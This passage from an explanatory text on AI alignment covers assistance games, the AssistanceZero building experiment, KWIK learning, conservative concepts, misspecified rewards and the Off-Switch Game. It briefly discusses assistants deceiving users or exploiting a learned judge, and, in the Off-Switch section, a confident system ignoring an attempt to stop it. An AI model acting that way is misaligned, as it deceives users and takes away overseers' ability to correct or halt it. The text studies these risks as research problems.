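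The method needs a simulated person to train with. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions and tested eight ways of simulating them. Simulations that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Those that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning worked best. The table shows how assistants affected this simulated person, who completed 90 to 93 percent of the house in every case:

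| Assistant | Simulated person's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, so if it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

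This is good evidence that a system can act usefully while uncertain among a vast number of goals, but weaker evidence about chatbots. The simulator had the true plan during training and could score every block, whereas most conversations have no such plan. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest giving a simulated user a written task and having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed it. They argue that an assistant trained this way would have less reason to deceive the user and a reason to ask questions, which training on ratings of single answers discourages. The assistant might still learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, as policies exploit errors in other learned rewards.

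### Flagging ambiguous cases

The same approach can help with concepts learned from examples. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses a method called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". The learner keeps every candidate concept that fits the labels so far. It classifies a new case only if all of them give the same label, and otherwise asks a person. For example, "a smiling person" and "anything shaped like a smile" give different labels to a molecular smiley face, so the learner would ask before making one.

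If the correct concept is among the candidates and people's answers are right, such a learner never misclassifies anything, and each answer rules out at least one candidate. In the earlier example with three yes-or-no features, eight concepts still fitted the labels and differed on three kinds of object, so three answers would identify the correct concept.

The set of candidates has to be small or simple, because a learner that considered every possible concept would have to ask about every unlabelled case. Efficient methods existed only for simple sets, such as a short list of concepts or weighted sums of a few features. The learner therefore needs an inductive bias narrow enough to limit the questions but broad enough to include the right concept.

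Taylor and colleagues also discuss conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels and can guarantee that the set includes the right one, say, 95 percent of the time. The guarantee requires new cases to be statistically similar to the old ones, and they may not be if an optimiser is searching for unusual cases. Even when it holds, a 5 percent error rate is too high if a single error could be disastrous.

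### Conservative concepts and concept extrapolation

A system might also avoid odd cases without asking about each one. Taylor and colleagues imagine teaching a machine to make screwdrivers by showing it 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. A simple concept that separates the two groups might include a tiny screwdriver that would be cheap to make but useless. A concept that included only exact copies of the examples would exclude every new screwdriver. The researchers want a conservative concept that includes ordinary new screwdrivers and excludes strange ones.

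One of their suggestions is to accept only objects that all the remaining candidate concepts classify as screwdrivers. Another is to detect anomalies, objects unlike anything in the training data. Neither method identifies which differences matter. A new shade of paint may be statistically unusual but harmless, while a small change in the metal could make the tool snap. The researchers admit it isn't clear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept.

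Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the argument about Occam's razor, has proposed a related programme, concept extrapolation, for extending a concept sensibly when features that always occurred together in training no longer do. In CoinRun, for example, the agent would have to work out that both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" fitted its rewards. It could then look for a route that achieves both, or ask which one mattered. KWIK starts with a list of candidates, but here the system has to construct the alternatives, which is the harder part when nobody has thought of them.

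Taylor and colleagues proposed research directions but did not test them. Disagreement alone may not be enough in practice, since the ensemble studied by Formenti and colleagues made most of its mistakes on comparisons with less disagreement.

### When the right reward is missing

All these methods can fail if the true reward is not among the candidates. Suppose one candidate predicts that a person will choose tea over coffee 60 percent of the time, another predicts 40 percent, and the real rate is 55 percent. If the system starts with equal probabilities and the person chooses tea 55 times in 100, it gives the first candidate a probability of 98 percent. After 110 times in 200, that probability is more than 99.9 percent, although both candidates are wrong.

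The system could also check whether its best candidate predicts the data well, and Taylor and colleagues call for learners that detect when none of their hypotheses do. But detecting a poor fit can take much more data than becoming confident in one candidate. Out of 200 choices, the first candidate predicts 120 for tea, and an actual count of 110 is within ordinary chance variation. Out of 2,000, it predicts 1,200, and a count of 1,100 would be very unlikely if the candidate were correct.

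Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method needs a reasonable approximation of the true reward among its candidates. If the robot described ground only by its colour values, for example, probably no weighted sum of those values would represent what Alice wanted. A larger set of candidates reduces this risk. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* describes the user's possible intentions in ordinary language, which can express far more than a few weighted features.

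### When the system becomes confident

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses an assistance game to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. A robot that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to allow this, because the person would stop it only when its action was bad. In the opening example, the person's answer plays the same role as the off switch.

The robot has less reason to defer to the person as it becomes more certain. In the opening example, asking is worthwhile only while the third candidate's probability is above 0.1 percent. Below that, the average loss that asking prevents is smaller than the 0.1 penalty for asking. A system could therefore stop asking, or ignore an attempt to stop it, because it has concluded that it already knows what the person wants.

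The system is right to stop asking if its conclusion is justified, since pointless questions waste people's time. *The Off-Switch Game* also shows that making a robot more uncertain than necessary reduces its expected value to the person. The danger is unjustified confidence, as in the tea example, where a system using the same 0.1 percent threshold would stop asking after 200 choices. A designer can require the system to accept a shutdown whatever its probabilities are, but that requirement does not come from uncertainty about the reward.

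### When the person cannot answer

The calculation also assumed that the person always answers correctly. Suppose they are wrong with probability e, whichever answer is right, and the system follows what they say. The expected result of asking becomes

0.95 × (1 − e) − 100 × 0.05 × e − 0.1 = 0.85 − 5.95e

With a 10 percent error rate, this is about 0.26. If the person is wrong more than about one time in seven, doing nothing is better than asking. A system that knew the error rate could ask an easier question, such as one about a specific consequence of the action.

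Asking more questions doesn't help if the system is wrong about the person's reliability. Evaluators who watched the simulated hand from one camera could have answered any number of questions about whether it was holding the object, and made the same mistake each time. People may also have no settled answer, as when someone from Ancient Greece is asked about life support. The system could then wait while people gather evidence or discuss the case, but waiting can do harm. A household robot can leave an unfamiliar object on the table, but a car that encounters one on a motorway has to act before anyone can reply.
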